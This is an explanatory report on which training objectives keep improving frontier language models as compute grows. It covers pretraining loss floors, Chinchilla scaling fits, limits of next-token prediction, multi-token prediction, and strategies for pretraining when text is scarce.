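# Scalable training objectives: which ones keep improving frontier models as compute grows

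## What it means for a training objective to scale

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which compute their output using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, which is a score for the model's output, and a program gradually changes the parameters to improve that score. Developers now use vastly more computation for this process than they did ten years ago, and how much the model improves as a result depends in large part on the objective. With some objectives, larger training runs keep producing better models, but with others progress stops early, or the score keeps improving while the model gets worse.

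A scalable objective keeps producing better models as developers train with more compute. Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from people interpreting "keeps producing" and "better" differently.

### How a score changes a model

In text prediction, a model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then checks the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter counts as 2 bits of surprise, one half as 1 bit, and certainty as zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprise over many tokens, and lower is better.

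The program then uses calculus to work out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient. The program shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, fetches new text and repeats the process. Training therefore reinforces anything that lowers the loss, including tricks the developers don't want, but gives no push toward a skill they do want if that skill doesn't affect the loss.

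Frontier models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards the many other methods as mostly ways of harnessing what this process produces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest assistant among the things RL teaches. RL requires someone to build the tasks and graders, whereas in pretraining the text already supplies an answer at every token.

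"Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For pretraining, it grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the amount of data, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains, so doubling both quadruples the compute. In RL, it also includes the operations used to generate the attempts. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure that includes RL, according to a clarification that the forum user backslashN relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Two runs with equal compute can end at quite different losses if one uses a better algorithm or cleaner text, so an improvement from one year's model to the next is not, by itself, evidence about how an objective responds to compute.

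### The fifth of seven factors

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It argued that clever techniques matter little and a few ingredients matter a great deal. He thought he had listed seven. Four are raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, and the length of training. The fifth is "an objective function that can scale to the moon". The sixth and seventh concern normalization or conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable enough for training to proceed. Amodei considers this basically the same hypothesis as *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay the computer scientist Rich Sutton published a couple of years later, though Sutton is skeptical of language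 models.

Amodei was reconstructing the list from memory, and his versions differ. In 2023, in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he said that he had not made the document public and gave a different list. It included the number of parameters and "symmetries", meaning an architecture that suits the structure of its data. It left out the length of training, and he had forgotten the seventh factor. The objective appears in both versions. In the earlier one, he said that a loss function that "isn't rich or doesn't incentivize the right thing" gets you nothing. This wording is more informative than the later one because it gives two requirements, and an objective could easily meet one but not the other.

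His examples in 2026 were the pretraining objective and the RL objective, which trains the model to reach a goal. He counted as RL both the objective rewards used for math and coding and the more subjective ones that come from human feedback. Next-token prediction is a specific formula, whereas RL is a template that accepts any reward, including useless ones. A program that learns tic-tac-toe by RL stops improving once it never loses, however much compute it gets, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. So the claim that RL scales can only be about particular rewards on particular tasks.

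In pretraining too, whether an objective scales depends on the data used with it, though this is less obvious. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did not generalize well, and that generalization began when GPT-2 was trained on a broad scrape of the web. Both models used the same objective.

### Three readings of "indefinitely"

Amodei has since told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, that the big blob of compute has a long way to go and that nothing is slowing down. His company's business depends on this being true. It is also unclear what would make the claim true, because "indefinitely" has at least three meanings here.

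In the most modest sense, a training objective scales if its score keeps improving with compute but never quite reaches its limit. Suppose every hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. After ten such increases, which multiply compute by 10<sup>20</sup>, about a thousandth of the original gap is left, and the next increase removes only half of that. An objective can therefore scale in this sense even when improving it further is no longer useful.

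A stricter reading is that the rate of gain holds, so that the next tenfold increase in compute, or the next year, brings as much improvement as the last. The best recent data on this come from OpenAI, which published the losses of 13 models on held-out text (text kept out of training) from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the independent evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation of the title, which seems right for the period they cover. But the data are plotted against release date, which combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and better data, so nobody can tell from them how much a unit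 of compute lowered the loss in 2026 compared with 2023. A fixed yearly drop also could not continue forever, since the loss cannot go below zero.

Most people care about scaling in the sense that useful ability keeps growing. Ability is related to the training loss, but the two can diverge. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had capability scores of 127 and 149 despite having about the same pretraining loss, with much of the gain coming from RL. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that benchmark scores among finished models vary a good deal even at similar pretraining compute. Amodei said in 2023 that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will learn to add or to program.

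Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* comes closest to measuring capability growth directly. The best score on the group's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and RL, but timing is weak evidence about causes, and this too is a rate per year rather than per unit of compute. Still, this is the kind of growth Amodei means when he talks of models going from a smart high school student to professional work, and it is the hardest kind to quantify.

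### When the measure stops and the learning does not

Most tests of ability report a pass rate, which has to flatten as it nears 100%, even if the model keeps improving. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) calculates the pass rate for tasks whose steps must all succeed as the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. If a model's error rate per step keeps falling tenfold, its pass rate will therefore flatten earlier on a test with 20-step tasks than on one with 2,000-step tasks.

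| Errors per step | Pass rate, 20-step tasks | Pass rate, 2,000-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | about 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 98% |

The model improves by the same factor from each row to the next. On the short test, the gains are 70 points, then 16, then less than 2, so anyone who plotted only that column would conclude that training had stopped helping by the third row. On the long test, the model is only starting to become useful at that point. But the long test doesn't detect the improvement between the first two rows. The same thing happens in practice with addition, where Amodei said in 2023 that the probability of the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets a sum right.

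Progress is hard to track over time when benchmark scores flatten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and introduces a statistical framework that puts many of them on one scale, so that a new, harder test can replace a saturated one.

This fixes the measurement, but it doesn't help a model whose training reward is the pass rate on the short tasks. At a pass rate of 99.98%, almost every attempt earns full reward, so the update has almost no differences between attempts to learn from. For the errors in the bottom rows of the table to keep falling, something else has to reduce them, such as harder tasks or a different objective. A flat curve may therefore mean that the measure has saturated or that learning has. Its shape alone doesn't show which, but a harder test or a finer score, such as errors per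 step, can.

### Four conditions

There is no agreed list of what an objective needs in order to scale. The four categories used below, room, signal, fidelity and supply, are this report's own. They are partly based on *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay that describes its content as mostly tacit knowledge. The essay also covers architectures, optimizers and infrastructure, which get little attention here.

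An objective has *room* when the best possible score is much better than the current model's. Tic-tac-toe runs out of room almost immediately. Classification often does too because, as the essay notes, a classifier can reach high accuracy using a small part of the information in its input. For example, a network can tell cats from dogs without modeling how light falls on fur. In next-token prediction, a model can improve its score by using anything in the text that helps it predict. Its loss can't fall below a minimum, called the irreducible loss, because no model could predict every word a person will choose.

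Room for improvement helps only if there is also *signal*, which means that a stronger model can still learn something from the examples. An unproved theorem leaves plenty of room, but if a model fails all of a thousand attempts, every reward is zero and the update has no successful attempt to reinforce. A task the model always solves provides no signal either. For text, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* recommends data with an almost continuous range of harder and rarer patterns, so that a model at any level has some that it is just able to learn.

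An objective has *fidelity* as long as a higher score still means a better model. When Patel asked in 2023 what would explain a plateau, Amodei suggested a loss of fidelity. The tokens that matter most for high-level programming are rare, so the other tokens might dominate the loss and drown the signal in noise. He did not expect this to happen. A milder version of the problem is probably real, though. The essay argues that a model trained on raw web text picks up forum styles and celebrity gossip well before any serious mathematics, which is why developers select their data so carefully. Fidelity can also hold in small models and fail in large ones. The essay's example is a bug that leaks a trace of the next token into the input. Large models learn to exploit the leak and their training collapses, but small models lack the capacity to do so, which means a small trial run would not reveal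 the problem.

Finally, the *supply* of data, tasks or checks must be able to grow with compute. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) explains that a larger model trained on a fixed dataset soon stops improving, because increasing one ingredient stops helping once another becomes the bottleneck. Amodei classed a shortage of data as a practical issue rather than a problem with the fundamental theory. That is a fair distinction, though a practical shortage may still limit a laboratory. He also thought RL would be slower to scale than next-token prediction, because RL requires people to design an objective, while next-token prediction already provides one.

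The conditions conflict with one another. Generating tasks by machine can relieve a shortage of supply, but a developer who generates millions of them can check few by hand, and errors in the grading then reduce fidelity.

### The shapes of the curves

Pretraining loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly as it approaches a floor, with each tenfold increase in compute removing about the same fraction of the remaining gap. On ordinary linear axes, the curve seems to flatten early. If the floor is subtracted and both axes are logarithmic, the same data form a straight line. People who disagree about whether pretraining has stalled are sometimes looking at the same data plotted in these two ways.

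For RL, Amodei reports a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points to the score. He says other companies have published such results for math contests and Anthropic sees them on a wide variety of tasks. If the score is a percentage, this trend can only describe the middle of the curve, since equal gains would eventually exceed 100%. A natural way to extend it is an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near the top.

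When the reward is only a proxy for what developers want, the proxy score keeps rising, while the quality it stands for rises at first, peaks and then declines. This is called overoptimization. In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, progress is usually measured by a rating against earlier versions. This rating has no built-in ceiling, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform against other opponents.

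Over a tenfold range of compute, the middle of an S-curve and a log-linear climb can be almost impossible to tell apart.

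## What next-token prediction keeps teaching and where its floor lies

Next-token prediction has the best-measured scaling curve of any objective used to train frontier models. How much further its loss can fall depends on how high the irreducible loss is.

### Entropy plus divergence

Take a single context, such as "She ordered a cup of". Let *p* be the true probability of each possible next token and *q* the probability the model gives it. The expected loss is the sum, over all tokens, of *p* × log(1/*q*). Since log(1/*q*) equals log(1/*p*) + log(*p*/*q*), the sum splits into two parts:

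*L*(*q*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first part, *H*(*p*), is the entropy of the next token, the surprise that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. The second is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, the extra surprise from using *q* instead of *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Averaged over all contexts, the first part is the irreducible loss and the second is the loss that training can reduce.

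Suppose "tea" comes next three times in four and "coffee" the rest of the time. The entropy is 0.81 bits, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.19 is reducible. A model that gives "tea" 70% can reduce its loss by only 0.009 bits. One that gives "tea" 99% has a much higher loss, 1.67 bits, because its loss is so large whenever "coffee" comes next.

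The learning signal comes from the same comparison. A language model gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes each token's score by an average amount proportional to *p* − *q*, the source's probability for that token minus the model's, so the push disappears only when the model matches the source. Unlike RL, this doesn't require the model to succeed first. A model that gave the right token one chance in a million gets a strong push toward it. The returns shrink quickly, though. If the source's probability for "tea" is 75%, raising the model's from 50% to 70% cuts the error by a factor of five, from 25 points to 5, but cuts the excess loss by a factor of about twenty.

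*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) explains what the reducible part of the loss consists of. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% chance turn up 70% of the time. A model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall word frequencies is perfectly calibrated but still has plenty to learn. For any calibrated model, the reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction. In the paper's experiments, adjusting the probabilities of 45 public models with a correction that didn't see the text reduced the loss by less than 0.34%. A better correction might reduce it further, but the reducible loss in these models seems to come mostly from missing information rather than poor calibration.

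### Why the floor is not human skill

The floor depends on how closely the context determines the next token, which can be much more closely than any person could work out. The identity therefore doesn't limit a model trained on human writing to the ability of the people who wrote it.

Someone who publishes a table of large numbers and their prime factors can choose the primes first and quickly multiply them. If each row lists the product first, a model predicting the row has to factor that number. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Similarly, the scientist who wrote a paper read the result off an instrument, but the model has to infer it from the description of the experiment. Writers also look things up and revise, and the model has to predict the polished version from left to right.

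Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people did worse at the task than even fairly small models of the GPT-3 generation. Model losses have kept falling since then.

The argument establishes less than it may seem to, for two reasons. First, the identity ignores how much computation prediction takes. The factors of a number are fully determined, so they add nothing to the entropy, but nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer, so any real model will stay above the theoretical floor on that table. Second, a model that matched its source exactly would reproduce human mistakes as often as people make them. It might have to compute the right answer to predict who will get it wrong, but the objective doesn't train it to give that answer in place of the mistake. That takes prompting or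 later training.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known estimate of the curve dates from 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with a formula in two variables, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

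The loss is in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The constant 1.69 is the researchers' estimate of the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

For Chinchilla, the two reducible terms are 0.083 and 0.163, which gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes 100 times the compute, lowers them to 0.038 and 0.086, for a loss of 1.81. This reduces the total loss by only 6% but halves the reducible part, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve it again.

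The constants are known less precisely than they are reported. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the data points from one of the Chinchilla paper's figures and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Its own fit is 1.817 + 482.0 / *N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085.4 / *D*<sup>0.366</sup>, which predicts that the same hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The floor in this fit, 1.817, is slightly higher than the 1.814 that the original formula predicts for the larger model, so the new fit rules out that loss at any scale, even though both fits describe largely the same runs.

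This happens because the fitted steepness of the curve depends on the assumed floor. A higher floor leaves less of the loss to reduce, and that smaller remainder appears to shrink faster. In one set of small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues raised the assumed floor from 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte, and the fitted exponent for model size rose from 0.187 to 0.199. Either fit can describe the existing runs.

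Such formulas work very well when the extrapolation is short. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used runs with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training, with an error of less than 0.5%. Someone planning the next training run can rely on this kind of forecast, but it is very little help in working out where the loss will level off.

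### What anyone knows about the floor

Around 1950, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text. He took the results to suggest that extra context stops helping after about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fit an entropy per character that falls in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If it kept falling this way, it would approach zero.

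Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the guessing game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the average surprise was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, a hundred times the length at which Shannon's estimates plateaued, although much more slowly than Hilberg's rule predicts. Wikipedia articles showed a similar decline, while poetry seemed to level off. Because the model results might have been misleading, they also counted pairs of characters directly and found weak but measurable dependence between characters thousands of places apart.

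Some of the late decline may come from the model gradually identifying the type of document, an explanation the researchers themselves consider. Whatever its cause, the decline means that text has no single floor. The floor is higher for a model given 500 characters than for one given 10,000, so developers can lower it by lengthening the context.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most careful recent estimates of this floor by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. For educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of context, they estimated it at 0.593 bits per byte, where a byte is about one character of English. The best model they measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, only 7% of that model's loss on this test is reducible.

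For a second sample, of web pages collected in August 2026 and with longer contexts, the estimated floor was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The statistical fit alone allowed floors as high as 0.352, but the range stops at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved that loss, the lowest of any model. I would treat the central estimate as a rough guide, since the range allows for anything from no further improvement on the best model to a reduction of more than a fifth in its loss.

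Some evidence that models can still improve doesn't depend on any estimate of the floor. Pooling the predictions of three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seed lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte. Randomness in the text can't account for that gain, so each model still had at least that much to learn.

For code, two formulas fitted to the same data give very different floors. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on programming code and measured their loss on a private codebase. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219. Farseer, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model, gave a floor of about 0.0000008. The average error was 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer. Farseer also did better on three larger test runs, so it is the better tool for planning.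 But no run came close to zero loss (the best of the three larger runs reached 0.254), and a small advantage in fit is weak evidence that loss would fall almost to zero with unlimited model size and data.

Luo and colleagues defend the near-zero limit by pointing out that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a finite collection, so each passage has exactly one continuation and the collection's entropy, measured this way, is close to zero. That is true of the training data, but I don't think it explains a limit for new code. A model can memorize what followed each passage in its training set, but that doesn't help it predict what follows a passage it has never seen. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, argue that pushing the training loss below the entropy of the text makes a model generalize worse, and they report better generalization from models trained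 to approach estimated entropies without going below them.

### Why the curve has the slope it has

For a long time, the exponents in these formulas came only from fits. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for data from two properties of the text, which they measure separately.

Researchers have found that the correlation between two tokens falls roughly as *n*<sup>−β</sup>, where *n* is the distance between them. A longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. The entropy of the next token given the previous *n* tokens approaches its limit roughly as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>.

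A model trained on *P* tokens learns from a finite sample of the language, and the chance fluctuations in that sample shrink as *P*<sup>−1/2</sup>. The model can learn a correlation at distance *n* only if its strength, *n*<sup>−β</sup>, exceeds this noise, so the furthest distance it can use grows as *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. Substituting that distance into the entropy formula gives a reducible loss that falls as *P*<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>. More data therefore helps mainly by letting the model use words from further back.

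For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values of γ (0.325) and β (0.88) predict an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Models trained from scratch on different amounts of each text followed these slopes closely, even though the theory was not tuned to the training curves. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for WikiText.

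The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well. The experiments support this for distances of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Frontier models work with contexts thousands of times longer, and in WikiText the correlations already fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If β changes with distance, so does the predicted slope. The theory also doesn't predict the height of the floor. Still, it gives a reason to expect that the slope depends largely on the data, in which case a better network of the same general kind would lower the curve without making it steeper.

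### Do the last small gains matter most?

People who favor further pretraining often say that the hardest abilities arrive with the last small improvements in loss. Arithmetic shows this is possible. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an ability, and training raises the probability of the right token there from one in a thousand to near certainty. The loss on that token falls by 6.9 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0007. The drop of 0.12 in the Chinchilla example could include more than 170 such changes. It could equally come from slightly better guesses about commas, because the average loss doesn't show which tokens improved.

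The table uses the losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on the August 2026 pages to show roughly how much of the gap between the smallest Pythia model and the estimated floor each larger model has closed. Pythia is a family of open research models.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Distance covered if the floor is 0.317 | Distance covered if the floor is 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 0% | 0% |
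| Pythia, 405 million parameters | 0.588 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 92% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 97% | 89% |

The 405-million-parameter model has already covered half the distance, yet it is of little practical use, though it can write passable sentences. Nearly everything people value in a language model comes from the other half. The pages are from 2026, so the newest model may owe part of its lead to knowing about more recent events, but that can hardly explain the whole pattern.

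It is less clear that the late gains consist of the *hardest* abilities. Scheibner and colleagues tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training and found that its predictions from short contexts neared their final quality early, while its predictions from long contexts kept improving. That agrees with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues and suggests that late gains come disproportionately from long-range structure. Some tasks that require long-range structure are hard, such as following a proof, but others are easier, such as remembering a character's name from the first chapter. So the evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that some of the late gains matter much more than their size suggests.

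Average scores on broad tests are easier to predict than individual skills. Bu and colleagues extend their formula from the loss to benchmark results, including accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the sensible ending to an everyday scene.

A positive loss floor doesn't put a ceiling on correctness either. Many programs meet the same specification with different variable names, so the next token of a program is uncertain even when a model could get the program right every time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt resolves. The ceiling is lower for creative writing, where what counts as right depends partly on the reader. Majumdar's survey of benchmarks is consistent with this. On math tests where the leading models score about the same, the top scores are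 nearly perfect, while scores on most writing tests have leveled off well below the maximum. But the judges who score writing disagree, so some of that shortfall may come from the grading.

### Do errors compound?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has popularized a long-standing criticism that a model writing one token at a time is bound to drift off course. In this argument, each token has an independent chance of being a fatal mistake, like a step in the multi-step tasks described earlier, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

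The identity partly supports this, because divergence adds up along a text. A model with 0.12 nats of excess loss per token accumulates 120 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for a statistical test to tell its writing from the source almost every time. But text can be easy to tell apart from human writing and still be correct. Writing one token at a time isn't the problem in itself, since a model with no excess loss would match the source's distribution exactly at any length.

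The argument is weakest where it assumes that errors are independent and fatal. A model that notices a wrong step can go back and fix it, and then the chance of failure no longer compounds with every token. Majumdar proves that the accumulated error stays bounded when each part of the output depends only on nearby parts, and that it has a lower bound when every part depends on every other. Occasional intervention by a perfect checker reduces the accumulated error. Majumdar gives code as an example of output with only local dependencies. I doubt that this holds for large programs, and Luo and colleagues list complex long-range dependencies among the features that distinguish code from ordinary language. The exponential formula is best reserved for long tasks where mistakes can't be caught.

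A related but stronger criticism is that in pretraining, the model always continues real text, so it never has to recover from its own errors. The loss also weights every token equally, even where one token determines the whole answer and the rest are routine.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a small puzzle that next-token training can fail to teach. Several chains of numbered points spread out from a common starting point. The model gets a scrambled list of the links and has to write the path from the start to a given endpoint. Only the first step is hard, because choosing the right chain means tracing it back from the end, and after that each point has a single onward link. During training the model always sees the correct earlier steps, so it learns to look up the next link, which gets every token right except the first. The models ended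 up guessing the first step at random, but they solved the puzzle when trained to write the path backward.

This qualifies the identity's guarantee. The loss on the first step was above its floor, so the model still had something to learn and a gradient to learn from. But that gradient carried too little information about how to trace a chain, and the model could already predict the other steps with the easy lookup, which removed the training signal they might have given.

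### Predicting further ahead

Developers can try to fix this short-sightedness while keeping left-to-right prediction, which diffusion models give up. Multi-token prediction adds output layers that predict the second, third and fourth tokens ahead from the same internal state, and training lowers the sum of all the losses. To do well, the network has to represent where the text is going without being given the correct tokens in between.

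Gloeckle and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, using 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of code. Predicting four tokens at once raised pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) from 30.0% to 33.8% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and from 22.8% to 24.0% on HumanEval, a similar test. Pass@1 fell from 2.8% to 1.6% on the introductory problems of APPS, a harder test. The gain was much larger for models that read single bytes, where the next symbol carries little information about the direction of the text. Predicting eight bytes at once raised pass@1 on MBPP from 19.3% to 32.3%.

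This method did worse than plain next-token prediction in models smaller than about 1.3 billion parameters and better in larger ones. But when the training data grew from 200 billion tokens to a trillion, its advantage fell from 3.8 points to 2.4 on MBPP and disappeared on HumanEval. Faster generation is a more dependable benefit. The extra layers can draft several tokens for the main model to check, which made generation on ordinary text about 2.7 times as fast.

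Four tokens is still a short distance, and entropy again limits what adding more layers can do, because nobody can predict the exact word a hundred tokens ahead. Future-summary prediction, a method from ICLR 2026, uses an extra layer to predict a summary of the text to come. The summary can be just the set of words that will appear, or a representation computed by a second model that reads the text from right to left. It leaves out the exact wording, so it is closer to a plan. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters pretrained this way reportedly did better on math, reasoning and coding tests than models trained with next-token or multi-token prediction. Two sizes are too few to show whether the advantage grows with compute. Neither multi-token nor future-summary prediction changes the entropy of the next token, so any lasting benefit has to come from helping the network find patterns that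 the ordinary loss already rewards.

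## Pretraining when compute grows faster than text

In the Chinchilla formula, model size and data reduce different parts of the loss, so developers can't make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If they kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model ever larger, the model-size term would shrink toward zero, but the 0.163 nats that come from limited data would remain. That is about two-thirds of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the estimated floor. Next-token prediction could still improve a lot, but more compute would no longer produce a better model.

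The formula is only a rough guide here because it implies that extra text helps small and large models equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text and found that larger models gained more from extra text. A shortage of text therefore hurts the largest models most.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold. Chinchilla-style training splits extra compute about equally between parameters and data, so four times the compute requires twice the text. Over five years, developers would need 32 times as much text, but web text would grow by only 16%. A developer who had already used all the text on the web would have to close a 28-fold gap by reusing text, generating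 more or getting models to learn more from each token.

### What repeated text is worth

The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Each pass over the data is called an epoch. A common rule of thumb, from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, is that repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four epochs.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated tokens by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If a model that reads a billion tokens twice reaches the same loss as one that reads 1.9 billion tokens once, each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, each token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about five epochs in runs with 20 training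 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

Repeating the training text too many times causes overfitting. The model memorizes particular passages, so its loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on held-out text. For 500 million tokens of text, Chai and Xiong's fitted curve reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute makes the model worse, however it is divided between parameters and epochs. Larger models overfit after fewer epochs. On a billion tokens, the best number of epochs was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and 4 for one with 2 billion.

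Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run. The quality of the text can also matter more than the quantity. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment in which, with the right training settings, repeated training on filtered text beat training on the unfiltered collection, which was ten times larger.

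### Unlimited compute, 200 million tokens

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so the limit they found may be partly due to that recipe. Kim and colleagues instead asked how good a model could get if text were scarce and compute were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this much text suits a model with 10 million parameters, so their largest model was 140 times that size.

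With the usual settings, extra compute soon made the models worse. Training for too many epochs raised the loss, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. The standard recipe's loss got no lower than 3.75.

The remedy was weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. A parameter that helps predict many passages keeps being pushed back up, while one that only stores a detail of a single passage tends to fade. The usual strength is 0.1. The best strength turned out to be 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew and fitted a power law, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions:

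*L* = 3.43 + 0.05 / *N*<sup>1.02</sup>

Doubling the parameters roughly halves the distance between the loss and its asymptote of 3.43. The largest model was already within about 0.04 of that asymptote, so making it bigger would have gained little. But 3.43 is far above the irreducible loss. When the researchers extended their fits to unlimited text, the curves leveled off between 1.89 and 1.96. Nearly all of the gap between the largest model and that range comes from having only 200 million tokens.

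An ensemble, which pools the predictions of several models that differ only in their random seed, reached a lower loss. With 300-million-parameter models, the loss approached 3.34 as more models were added, and three were enough to get below 3.43. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the limit to 3.27. These settings make each model overfit more, which hurts a single model but may help an ensemble, because its members then learn different patterns in the data.

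The researchers estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 with infinitely many models of infinite size. They calculated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss.

Large ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but compressing them into a single model preserves much of the gain. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed it with the real text and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on both. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size.

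### Ranking recipes by where they end up

Researchers usually compare training recipes at equal compute. But if text is fixed and compute quadruples every year, a comparison at today's budget can pick the wrong recipe, because the one with the lower asymptotic loss eventually does better. In these experiments, the settings that produced the best single model did not produce the best large ensemble.

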